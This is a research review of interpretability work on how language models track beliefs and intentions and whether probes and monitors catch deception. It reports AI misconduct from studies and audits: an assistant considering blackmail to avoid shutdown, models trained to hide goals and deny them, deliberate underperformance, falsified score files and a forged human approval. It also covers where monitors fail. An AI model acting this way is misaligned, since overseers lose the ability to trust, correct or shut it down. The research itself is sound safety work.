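*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Under the prompt's rules, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". So Bob believes the bottle contains beer, and he has no belief about the cup.

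Many models found this hard, especially when the story also stated who could see whom.

| Model | Neither sees the other | Story states who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Prakash and colleagues studied the three models that scored above 80% on both versions, and did most of the work on Llama 3 70B. They found that it relies on what they call lookbacks, which work rather like a cloakroom. One copy of a ticket stays with the coat and another goes with the owner, and matching the two retrieves the coat. For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the steps are:

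1. The model tags each character, container and drink with its place in the order of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer each get a "first" tag, and Carla, the cup and coffee each get a "second" tag. These ordering IDs are close relatives of the binding IDs described earlier.
2. Attention heads copy the tags of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", which also has its own tag, "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention heads carry copies of their tags to the last token of the prompt.
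4. The tags at the last token match those at "beer", so the last token receives the tag "first drink".
5. This tag also has a match at "beer", and the second match retrieves the word itself.

To test the account, the researchers used interchange interventions, which are patches whose effect on the answer a proposed algorithm predicts in advance. Suppose the question in the first prompt is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the second prompt's story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If this activation already contains the answer word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the tag "first drink", the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the first story but the wrong answer to both prompts. Patches between layers 34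 and 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". This is strong evidence for the account, because the answer "beer" is hard to explain otherwise.

In another test, the researchers changed the tags at the characters and containers. The model's answer stayed the same because both copies of each tag changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the copies in the question changed, and the model named the other drink.

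If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should also believe that the cup contains coffee. The model seems to create another tag at the sentence about who sees whom, and to use a copy of it at later tokens to retrieve information about Carla. Patching that sentence from a story in which Bob can see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink only in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but both together did, as we would expect if two copies of a tag have to match. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what the model retrieves, though it is probably Carla's ordering ID.

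In these stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. Because no character has a false belief, the experiments explain how a model tracks who knows what, but not how it keeps a false belief separate from the facts. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same mechanism in BigToM, a set of stories that does include false beliefs.

### Keeping a false belief apart from the facts

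Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models with 7 to 14 billion parameters texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for small subspaces that controlled the models' answers. One subspace, which they call the value slot, contains the colour but does not separate belief from reality. A slot fitted to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about the real colour, 87% to 95% as strongly, depending on the model.

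The separation happens at the end of the question, in subspaces that Steele and colleagues call routers. They patched the router's contents from a text about a different object in a different colour into a question about the cup. The model's answer switched between "red" and "blue" every time, whereas it would have been the other object's colour if the router contained a colour. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

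The value slot also holds beliefs that the model has to work out from what Anna saw. So lookbacks may be one way the model fills the slot, and plain statements like "Anna believes" may be another.

A linear probe perfectly distinguished words for the believed colour from words for the real one, even though the slot that controlled the answer did not carry this distinction. Finding "the fund is safe" in a model's activations is therefore not enough for a monitor to establish that the model treats the claim as true, since it could be what the client believes. Each text had only one believer, so the experiment can test whether a model separates Anna's belief from reality, but not whether it separates her belief from Ben's.

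Most other evidence has the same limitation. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models watched short videos of two figures, one of them the protagonist, moving between three rooms on a grid. Closed doors block the figures' view, so the protagonist can miss something that an all-seeing observer would know. The researchers trained a separate linear probe on each attention head of the video-and-text models LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. From the middle layers onwards, many heads distinguished correct from incorrect statements about what the protagonist believed, and the most sensitive heads also separated the protagonist's perspective from the observer's. Shifting the outputs of such heads along the probes' directions improved the models' answers. But the observer is always right, so these heads too could be distinguishing one figure's belief from the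 facts.

*Mechanist* (2026) reports a similar division that an AI system for interpretability research found. Some attention heads seem to support factual judgments, and others support judgments about another person's belief. When the factual heads fail, the other person's belief distorts the model's factual judgments. When the belief heads fail, the model's own knowledge overrides its judgment of what the person believes.

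Models may also represent other people's beliefs less reliably than the observer's perspective. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which representations of the observer's perspective were fairly stable, but those of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. A probe for what the user believes would therefore need testing on many wordings.

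### A separate subspace for each agent

The best evidence that a network can keep separate records for several parties comes from much smaller models. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols produced by simple artificial agents. Each agent has a hidden state. It receives a symbol from another agent, outputs one of its own, and changes state according to fixed probabilities. To predict the next symbol well, the transformer has to estimate every agent's hidden state, and the paper calls these estimates beliefs.

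Suppose agents A and B have two states each, and A is in its first state with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. A joint record, the tensor product of the two estimates, lists the probabilities of all four combinations, which are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. But a network could store just 0.8 and 0.5 without losing information. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that separate records are always enough if the agents' states start out independent and the network sees everything the agents output. For *N* agents of one kind that they tested, a joint record needs 9*ᴺ* − 1 numbers and separate records need 8*N*. With five agents, that is 59,048 numbers compared with 40.

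The trained transformers kept a separate estimate for each agent. In the main experiment, linear probes recovered the estimates for both agents almost perfectly, with an *R*² of at least 0.992. With three to five agents, the number of directions the activations mainly used was within one of the number predicted for separate estimates. The researchers then replaced the estimate for one agent with one from a different sequence and left the other agent's unchanged. This moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new combination of estimates, although the method did not work for every kind of agent.

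Hiding one agent's symbols can remove the advantage. In one test, the best estimate then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because the estimate for one agent depended on the estimate for the other. The transformers trained on these sequences also used more dimensions. Representing the two parties to a conversation separately might likewise be harder for a language model that is given only one side.

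However, these beliefs differ in kind from Bob's, because the subspace for agent A contains the transformer's estimate of A's state, not A's view of the world or of B. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to represent several agents separately, but it does not test whether the network represents what those agents think about each other.

### Who is angry, and at whom

Large language models do not seem to have a permanent subspace for each party, at least for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found a direction for each of 171 emotion words by averaging the model's activations over stories in which a character feels that emotion and subtracting the average across all the emotions. They also used dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant have different emotions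 to test whether the model represents the two speakers' emotions differently.

The model represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, whether the present speaker is the human or the assistant. The direction for the human's anger during the human's turn is very similar to the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. Directions for the present speaker's emotions are nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. The same pattern appeared when generic names replaced "Human" and "Assistant". Bogdan and Lindsey's slots for the current and previous character also depended on each character's current role, not identity.

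The model can still recover whose emotion is whose. In texts that assigned different emotions to two people and then mentioned both again in another sentence, the probe for each person's emotion became active again where that person was mentioned. This happened only in later layers, which suggests that the model retrieves the emotion as needed.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal of a character's emotion that stays on throughout that character's turns, whatever the character is talking about. A probe trained to find it identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little to do with emotion. A monitor that reads one token may therefore miss a character's anger, even if the model could retrieve it a sentence later.

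These directions represent an emotion, such as anger, without its target. Each one is an average over about 1,200 stories, which would remove most information about whom the emotion is directed at. The experiments with two people varied who had each emotion but not its target, so they can't show whether the model distinguishes "Anna is angry at Ben" from "Anna is angry at Carla". The directions for the other speaker's emotions are a little closer to representing a relation, because they also seem to include how the present speaker might react.

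In one blackmail test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that the executive who is about to restrict its access is having an affair. Steering an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 along a "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and steering it towards "calm" made blackmail rarer. But in one transcript, the "desperate" direction was strongly active both when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret and when the assistant planned to use the affair against him. A monitor could not tell from that direction alone which of them was the blackmailer.

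### Beliefs about beliefs

A deceiver needs some idea of what the target believes, and a careful one also considers what the target suspects. Tests of such reasoning are often easier than they look. Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone move a cake, and each knows that the other is watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" mentions two beliefs, but knowing where the cake is is enough to answer it.

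*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how many questions in existing tests avoid this problem. A question passed only if each step in the chain, such as what Amy thinks and what Amy thinks Ben thinks, depended on a different event. Only 36% of the two-belief questions in the ToMi test passed, and only 2.5% of the four-belief questions in the Hi-ToM test.

They then wrote new questions that all meet it. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 74% on questions about one character's belief, 45% on beliefs about beliefs, and 20% on chains of four beliefs. People answered 33% of the questions correctly overall, though they could not reread the stories. With extended reasoning, the models' average on chains of four rose to 61%, so their low scores were partly due to having to answer immediately.

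To see where wrong answers come from, You et al. blocked attention to one paragraph at a time in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event made the correct answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs for the intermediate steps had much smaller effects. Many wrong answers would have been right for a shorter chain of beliefs, and these usually depended most on the paragraph for that shorter chain. When the question was about one character's belief about another's belief, most errors gave the second character's own belief. For example, when asked what Amy thinks Ben believes, the model would answer with what Ben believes.

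Researchers know something about which evidence a model uses to answer questions about what one agent believes or intends about another, but little about how it represents the answer. In preliminary tests, Steele and colleagues found that a belief about a belief used the same value slot as an ordinary belief but had its own router. Each of these findings comes from a single model.

A probe for what a deceiver thinks the target believes could make the same mistake as these models. In most stories the deceiver is right about the target's belief, so a probe could score well by detecting what the target actually believes. It would need testing on stories where the deceiver is wrong about that belief, for example because the client already knows the fund is risky.

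### Intentions towards others

Very few researchers have looked inside models for representations of one agent's intentions towards another. The closest evidence concerns what a user wants from the model. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two messages in each pair end with the same words, and only an earlier sentence reveals what the sender wants.

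Kwon trained linear probes on the activation just before the model's reply. In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes identified the sender's wish with 100% accuracy on phrasings absent from their training data. A classifier that used only the words in the message scored 48%. When the message only implied the wish, for instance by mentioning that a birdhouse was a birthday present or part of a portfolio, the probes scored 87% to 95%. The word-based classifier scored 65% on these messages, so the words alone carried some of the information.

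Three of the six models often did not follow the wish. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wish for recognition only 65% of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. Steering it along a related direction raised the rate to 98%. But the steering could also override an explicit request, so it does more than make the model follow the user's wishes.

Kwon's probes provide evidence about one part of helping, since a helper has to know what the other agent wants. They can detect what the user wants, but not whether anyone has adopted that goal as their own. And because the user is always the one who wants something from the model, the probes could work by detecting a simple "wants criticism" feature, without identifying who has an intention towards whom.

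Dialogues between two people with different aims are a better setting for that question, but the results so far are hard to interpret. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) ran one copy of a model on negotiation and persuasion dialogues, passed its activations from a single layer to a second copy, and asked the second copy about each party's beliefs, desires and intentions. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In negotiations, the second copy identified a party's intention at most 21% of the time. In persuasion dialogues, it reached about 91% for the person being persuaded but only 44% for the persuader, whose role is closer to a deceiver's.

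Activations from the first few layers generally worked best, and the paper concludes that models encode mental states early. A simpler explanation is that these activations still mostly encode the words of the dialogue, so the second copy could read them almost as text and infer the intentions itself. In that case, the scores are weak evidence of whether or where the first copy represents intentions.

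No published study seems to have found representations of helping or hindering inside a language model, or tested whether a model's activations distinguish "Anna wants Ben to believe it" from "Ben wants Anna to believe it". Probes for a model's own deceptive intent exist, but they do not have to make this distinction because the model is always the possible deceiver.

Researchers could extend the methods used for beliefs to intentions. Suppose Bob sees Carla fill a cup with tea, Carla later replaces the tea with coffee, and Bob tells a customer that the cup contains tea. Bob is probably lying if he saw the replacement, but he is making an honest mistake if he didn't. A researcher could patch only the sentence about what Bob saw and check whether the model changes its answer to "Is Bob trying to mislead the customer?" If it does, the model's judgment of Bob's intention depends on its representation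 of his belief. A second version, in which the customer misleads Bob, would test whether the model also represents whose intention it is.

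## Whether probes for deception find deception

Researchers have looked for deception inside language models more often than for any other relation between agents. In 2024, a team at Anthropic published SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with labels such as deception, manipulation and secrecy. The team warned against reading too much into these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A feature with such a label may also represent a topic rather than a relation between agents.

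Distinguishing a model's lies from its honest statements is a harder test of SAE features. Moustafa and colleagues tried this with an SAE for Gemma 2 27B, so their results aren't direct evidence about the Claude features. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Across four test sets, linear probes averaged 0.48 on the SAE features and 0.50 on the raw activations. Neither probe generalized from its training data to the test sets, and using SAE features did not help.

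### How researchers train a deception probe

Many deception probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied it to Gemma 2 9B in these steps:

1. They collected about 200 short factual statements, some true and some false.
2. They entered each statement as the model's own reply to two different instructions. One was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaced "an honest" with "a deceptive".
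3. They averaged the activations at one layer over all tokens of the reply except the last five. The probe therefore reads "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.
4. They trained a linear probe to predict which instruction the model had received.

The two replies contain the same words, so the probe has to use something that the model carried over from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the model carried over an intention to deceive. Their evidence comes from 2,000 probes trained with different settings. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%.

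Those figures show that the content of the statements hardly matters. But they would be much the same if the probe detected the kind of person the model was pretending to be, or a trace of the word "deceptive". The method also leaves out most of the relation between deceiver and deceived. The statements have no particular audience, so there is no one to deceive and no false belief to cause, and the model is always the speaker.

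Even so, the original probe scored above 0.96 on scenarios that contain more of the deception relation, such as a model concealing insider trading from its manager. It also flagged harmless fiction and role-play, as we would expect if it had partly learned to detect pretending.

### Probes that carry over to new falsehoods

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest accuracies in *Caught in the Act*. They had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes' accuracy was near chance in the smallest models, 70% to 80% in the larger ones, and above 90% in a larger model trained to reason.

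They then ablated the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two of the larger ones. Deception in this sense clearly does not depend on one direction. The directions could be redundant copies of the same information, or separate clues such as tone and confidence, so the result doesn't show that the models have 100 deception features.

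If a model knows the right answer but argues for a wrong one, it disbelieves what it says, which is one of the mental states involved in deception. But the model is doing what the user asked, so there is no one for it to deceive. Boxo and colleagues accept that such arguments may not be true deception, partly because models may not be consistent enough to have intentions.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about disbelief. They deliberately chose a narrower target than deception, the "knowing falsehood", which is a statement that the model believes to be false. Their probes should therefore detect cases like Sartre's prisoner, who disbelieved what he said although it was true, but they are not meant to detect cases like Mary, who misled John with a true statement.

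The probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, nearly all written by other models or people. In each, the context or common knowledge settles whether the last reply is false. In most, that reply answers a follow-up question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends only on the last reply.

| Earlier answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
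| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

This control is useful because a probe that detected only whether the earlier answer was deceptive would get half of these cases wrong, as would one that detected only the word "No". To succeed, a probe must use information about how the reply relates to the earlier answer. However, the assistant is the speaker in all four cases.

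The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and the truth from another.

The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, and just over 0.8 for two that concealed information about the user's gender. It was 0.63 for a version trained to do badly at maths on purpose, but rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. This version may not have believed it had the goal without the example.

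One of the eight versions provides evidence that the probes were detecting more than a question's mention of something from the model's training. This version promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to users of the free service, and it denied doing so to both. The probes detected the denials to business customers almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. The training was the same for both, but the goal was active only with business customers.

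These results are strong evidence that probes can detect a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes. But the probes may not have been necessary. Asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.91 for both methods. Neither method shows whether the model wanted the user to believe the denial.

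### Why one probe does not catch every lie

If deception had a single feature, a good probe for one kind of lie should work for the others. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by writing 57 pairs of instructions and training probes on each pair. They based 23 of the pairs on a list that includes bluffing, concealment and exaggeration. They evaluated the probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses.

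| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.69 |
| Best single probe | 0.72 |
| Best probe for each test set, chosen afterwards | 0.80 |

The last figure is inflated, because choosing the best instructions after seeing the scores would raise the average even if the differences were random. But some of the chosen instructions did suit their test sets. For models that contradicted known facts under pressure, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC from 0.37 to 0.70. For models that deliberately did badly on tests, instructions about concealment worked well, though they only reached 0.66.

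For nine of the ten test sets, probes trained on part of the set scored at least 0.99 on the rest. So the activations distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones, but apparently not in the same way across all ten sets.

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on cases where Mistral Small 3.1 denied knowing about a dangerous subject that it did know about. Most of the probes had an AUC between 0.12 and 0.19, which means they usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. They conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from the lies used in training.

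Tone could be a simpler explanation. In the training data, honest answers often admit a problem and deceptive ones reassure the user. In the test, the lie is a cautious "I don't know" and the honest answer is a confident "yes", so a probe that detected reassurance would rate the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. This can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained without this data had already got similar scores in the benchmark that the test came from.

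Probes may fail because they rely on the wrong parts of the activation. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B playing deceptive characters. It scored 0.61 on a test where the model deliberately performed badly. They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data varies most. A probe that used only about 14 well-chosen components scored 0.83 on the same test, although it was also trained only on the role-play data.

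Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new test to choose the components, so the method would not work for an unfamiliar kind of deception. But the experiment shows that different kinds of deception can share something a probe can detect. The ordinary probe relied mainly on other components, which seemed to represent surface features of the role-play. The researchers did not intervene on the shared components, and it is unclear whether these represent disbelief, concealment or something else.

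Most training examples come from models told to deceive, which may be the most serious limitation. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found prompted deception far easier to detect than spontaneous deception, with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 compared with 0.53 to 0.72, although the spontaneous lies were often subtle.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfect on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception did less well on the spontaneous kind. The probes trained on instructed deception were also no better than chance at identifying the type of deception. One possible explanation is that an instruction to deceive adds an easy signal, and a probe trained with that signal learns little else.

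### A model that thinks it is doing right

A probe that detects disbelief or inner conflict should miss a model that sincerely thinks its harmful conduct is right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond with hostility to one harmless topic. The "Liar" gave only the hostile response, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification that presented hostility as a way to protect the user.

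One probe, based on questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", read the activations before the models began to respond. In the layers where intentions seemed to form, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original, harmless model 33%, so the Fanatic looked no worse than a normal model. A second probe, applied between the justification and the response, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic.

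However, the Liar is openly hostile and leaves nobody with a false belief, so it isn't lying. The probes seem to have detected something like the model's recognition that its conduct was harmful, which is neither a type of act nor a relation to a target. The Fanatic resembles someone making an honest mistake, so a deception detector that missed it could be working correctly, though it would still be a poor safeguard against harmful models.

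It is also unclear whether the Fanatic believed its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the probe had missed the model because its belief was sincere, the wording should have mattered less.

The paper also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is complicated enough to look random. But the trigger in the experiment was a single, easily recognised topic, so the proof doesn't explain why the probes failed.

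### What deception would have to look like inside a model

Smith and colleagues argue that a detector can generalise only if some mechanism is consistently present when a model deceives; without one, better training data would not be enough. They compare this to interrogating people, which works to the extent that lying makes people nervous.

Deception is easiest to detect when the model has a feature that must be active whenever it deceives, even if that feature doesn't cause the deception. Even a feature that marks statements as true or false, regardless of who makes them, would help a lie detector. The hardest case is an imaginary model that looks up each answer in an enormous table. Some of its answers might look like strategic deception, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the others.

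In a more realistic hard case, a language model could deceive people systematically without having any feature for deception. Similarly, a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where one piece moves out of the way of another piece's attack, may have no representation of a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a separate search for the best move.

The models available in 2025 usually had to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deception, so a monitor could simply read the plan. Smith and colleagues doubt this will last, because future models may be able to plan without writing, or may learn to hide what they write.

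A detector could also work without a deception feature, by comparing the parts of deception. A model might represent what it believes, what it is saying and what it wants the user to think, but not the combination, in which case a detector would have to read each part separately. The probes in *Telling FIBS* show that the first two can be compared. Reading the third is harder, because it is an intention about someone else's belief.

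Researchers also have to know which examples are deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe three cases that look deceptive but may not be, because each may lack a different element of deception.

In the first case, the missing part may be a real target for the deception. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, has a model play a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility who must hide a possible security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and gaze, as a novel would. When the researchers asked it what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often suggested AI safety researcher. The model may be playing a role, like an actor who says something false on stage without trying to deceive the audience, so a probe trained on such replies could learn to detect acting instead of deception.

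In the second case, the speaker may not think the statement is false. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed, its false statements about itself were honest mistakes.

In the third case, the model doesn't seem to have intended to be believed. When a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question and said the right answer would help them build a weapon, Gemma gave a wrong answer, but often told the user afterward that it had done so deliberately.

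Smith and colleagues think that studying agents could help, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If an agent tells a user that a file is safe to delete but secretly makes a copy first, the copy is evidence about what the agent believed. Conversation alone rarely provides such evidence.

### Who is deceiving whom

These experiments vary whether the model is honest, but none includes a role-swapped control, in which someone else deceives the model. Some transcripts in *Telling FIBS* come from games of deception, in which an honest player may be the target of other players' lies. Scoring those cases separately would help show whether a probe distinguishes deceiving from being deceived.

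Researchers could also design such a test directly. Suppose a tool reports that a backup has failed, and the conversation continues in one of three ways:

- The assistant tells the user that the backup succeeded.
- The user, who has also seen the report, tells the assistant that the backup succeeded, and the assistant politely corrects them.
- The assistant accurately explains that an engineer saw the report and told a client that the backup succeeded.

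All three conversations contain the same report and the same false claim. A probe for the model's own deception should respond only to the first. A probe that responds to all three detects deception as a topic and would constantly raise false alarms about an assistant that advises fraud victims.

A monitor has to distinguish deceiving someone from talking about deceit. Reading only the assistant's words would help with the second conversation but not the third, where the assistant itself describes a deception. The same distinction is why it matters that the original instruction-based probe flagged fiction.

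Audits with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is ready to output, provide an informal comparison of the two roles. In one audit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that the auditor had fabricated. The lens listed "fake", "injection", "false" and "fraud", apparently because the model had recognised the trick. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had a second AI agent approve its action, then wrote a message that presented the approval as a human's. The lens listed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message.

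In the first audit someone was trying to deceive the model, while in the second the model was deceiving someone. The word "injection" hints at the direction in the first case, since a prompt injection is done to a model. But a monitor that searched for "fraud" would raise the same alarm in both. The audits are not a matched pair, and better-matched pairs would be easy to construct.

The best hint of a link between deception and the speaker comes from a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it ordinary requests for code, made its reply begin with "I", and applied the lens to that word. In one example, the lens's list of words included "fake", "secretly", "trick" and "deliberately", while the list for a normal version of the model included "code", "request" and "prompt". Across 40 requests, words like "fake" and "secretly" were more common at "I" than on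 average in replies the model wrote freely. The researchers suggest that the model may associate the tendency to cheat with its own identity.

The effect appeared when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet practised it, so the words could reflect a strong association between coding and cheating. Replacing "I" with "The user" would be a simple test. If "secretly" and "trick" became less common, they would probably have more to do with the speaker than the topic.

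### Coercion and helping

There is much less evidence on coercion, and most of it comes from a few audits. In a version of the blackmail test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. While the model read about the affair, the lens listed "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, the list included "threat", "survival" and "shutdown", and just before the model's reply, it included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution".

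Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to itself and then considering coercion. Their interpretation fits the order of the words, but it relies on knowing the story. "Threat" could refer to what the executive is doing to the model, and "threatening" to what the model might do to him. "Leverage" is a better sign of coercion because it suggests that one party has power over another, but it doesn't show which party has it.

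The lens also listed "leverage" when the model went on to refuse blackmail, so the list isn't evidence of an intention to coerce either. In 180 ordinary runs of the test, the model never attempted blackmail. It often said it was probably being tested, and the lens listed words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which shows that it was capable of choosing blackmail.

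The word "manipulation" is also ambiguous, since one can manipulate data or a person, and the lens gives the word one score whatever its sense. It appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance and instead typed false figures into the file that recorded its score. A monitor that searched for "manipulation" would have found real misconduct here, but not one agent manipulating another.

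These examples contain few of the parts of coercion. A list with "leverage" and "threatening" suggests a type of act, but it doesn't show the demand, what would happen if the target refused, or the target's baseline. It couldn't distinguish a threat from a warning. A researcher could test for that distinction by comparing the agent that would delete an engineer's records after a shutdown with the one that merely knows the shutdown would destroy them.

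The closest evidence about helping in the audits concerns sympathy. Gurnee and colleagues wrote nine messages in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical advice, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. In Claude, words like "sorry", "loss" and "sympathy" ranked near the top of the lens's list while the model was still reading the message. In a version without the training that turns a model into an assistant, these words tended to rank high only once the reply began. This suggests the training made the model prepare its response earlier.

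"Sorry" and "sympathy" fit the assistant's attitude to the user, but "loss" and "grief" could equally describe the user's situation. Even a clear sign of sympathy would not show that the model had adopted the user's goal, because an assistant could feel sympathy for the user, or sound as if it did, and still give advice that serves another purpose.

When Haralambiev read the Fanatic's middle layers with the logit lens, the reading changed from "helpful" to "protect", although the model was about to be hostile to the user. The signal for "hate" remained positive throughout, unlike in the Liar. Haralambiev takes this to mean that the model had come to treat hostility as a form of help, but the words could also come from the justifications it had learned to write, which are about protecting users. Either way, a monitor looking for signs of helpfulness would have found them in a model that was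 hostile to its users.

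## Whether descriptions in words can report relations, and whether monitors need them

Unlike the Jacobian lens's lists of words, a sentence can show who is deceiving whom, so a tool that turns activations into sentences might detect relations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026.

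### From an activation to a sentence and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation. The estimate should be close only if the description contains much of the information in the activation.

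Training has two stages:

1. **Imitating summaries.** The researchers cut off texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. **Joint training.** The summaries are no longer needed. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor can turn back into the original. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions.

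The score compares the reconstruction *ĥ* with the original activation *h*, and uses the average activation *h̄* as a baseline:

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable, but the first stage and a penalty for drifting from ordinary language keep the descriptions readable.

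### What the descriptions contained in audits

Some descriptions from Anthropic's audits include roles. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader, which identifies both a deceiver and a target. In a version of the blackmail test, a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations included "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which makes the model the target.

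The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), signs of this suspicion appeared in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. When the auditor had no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

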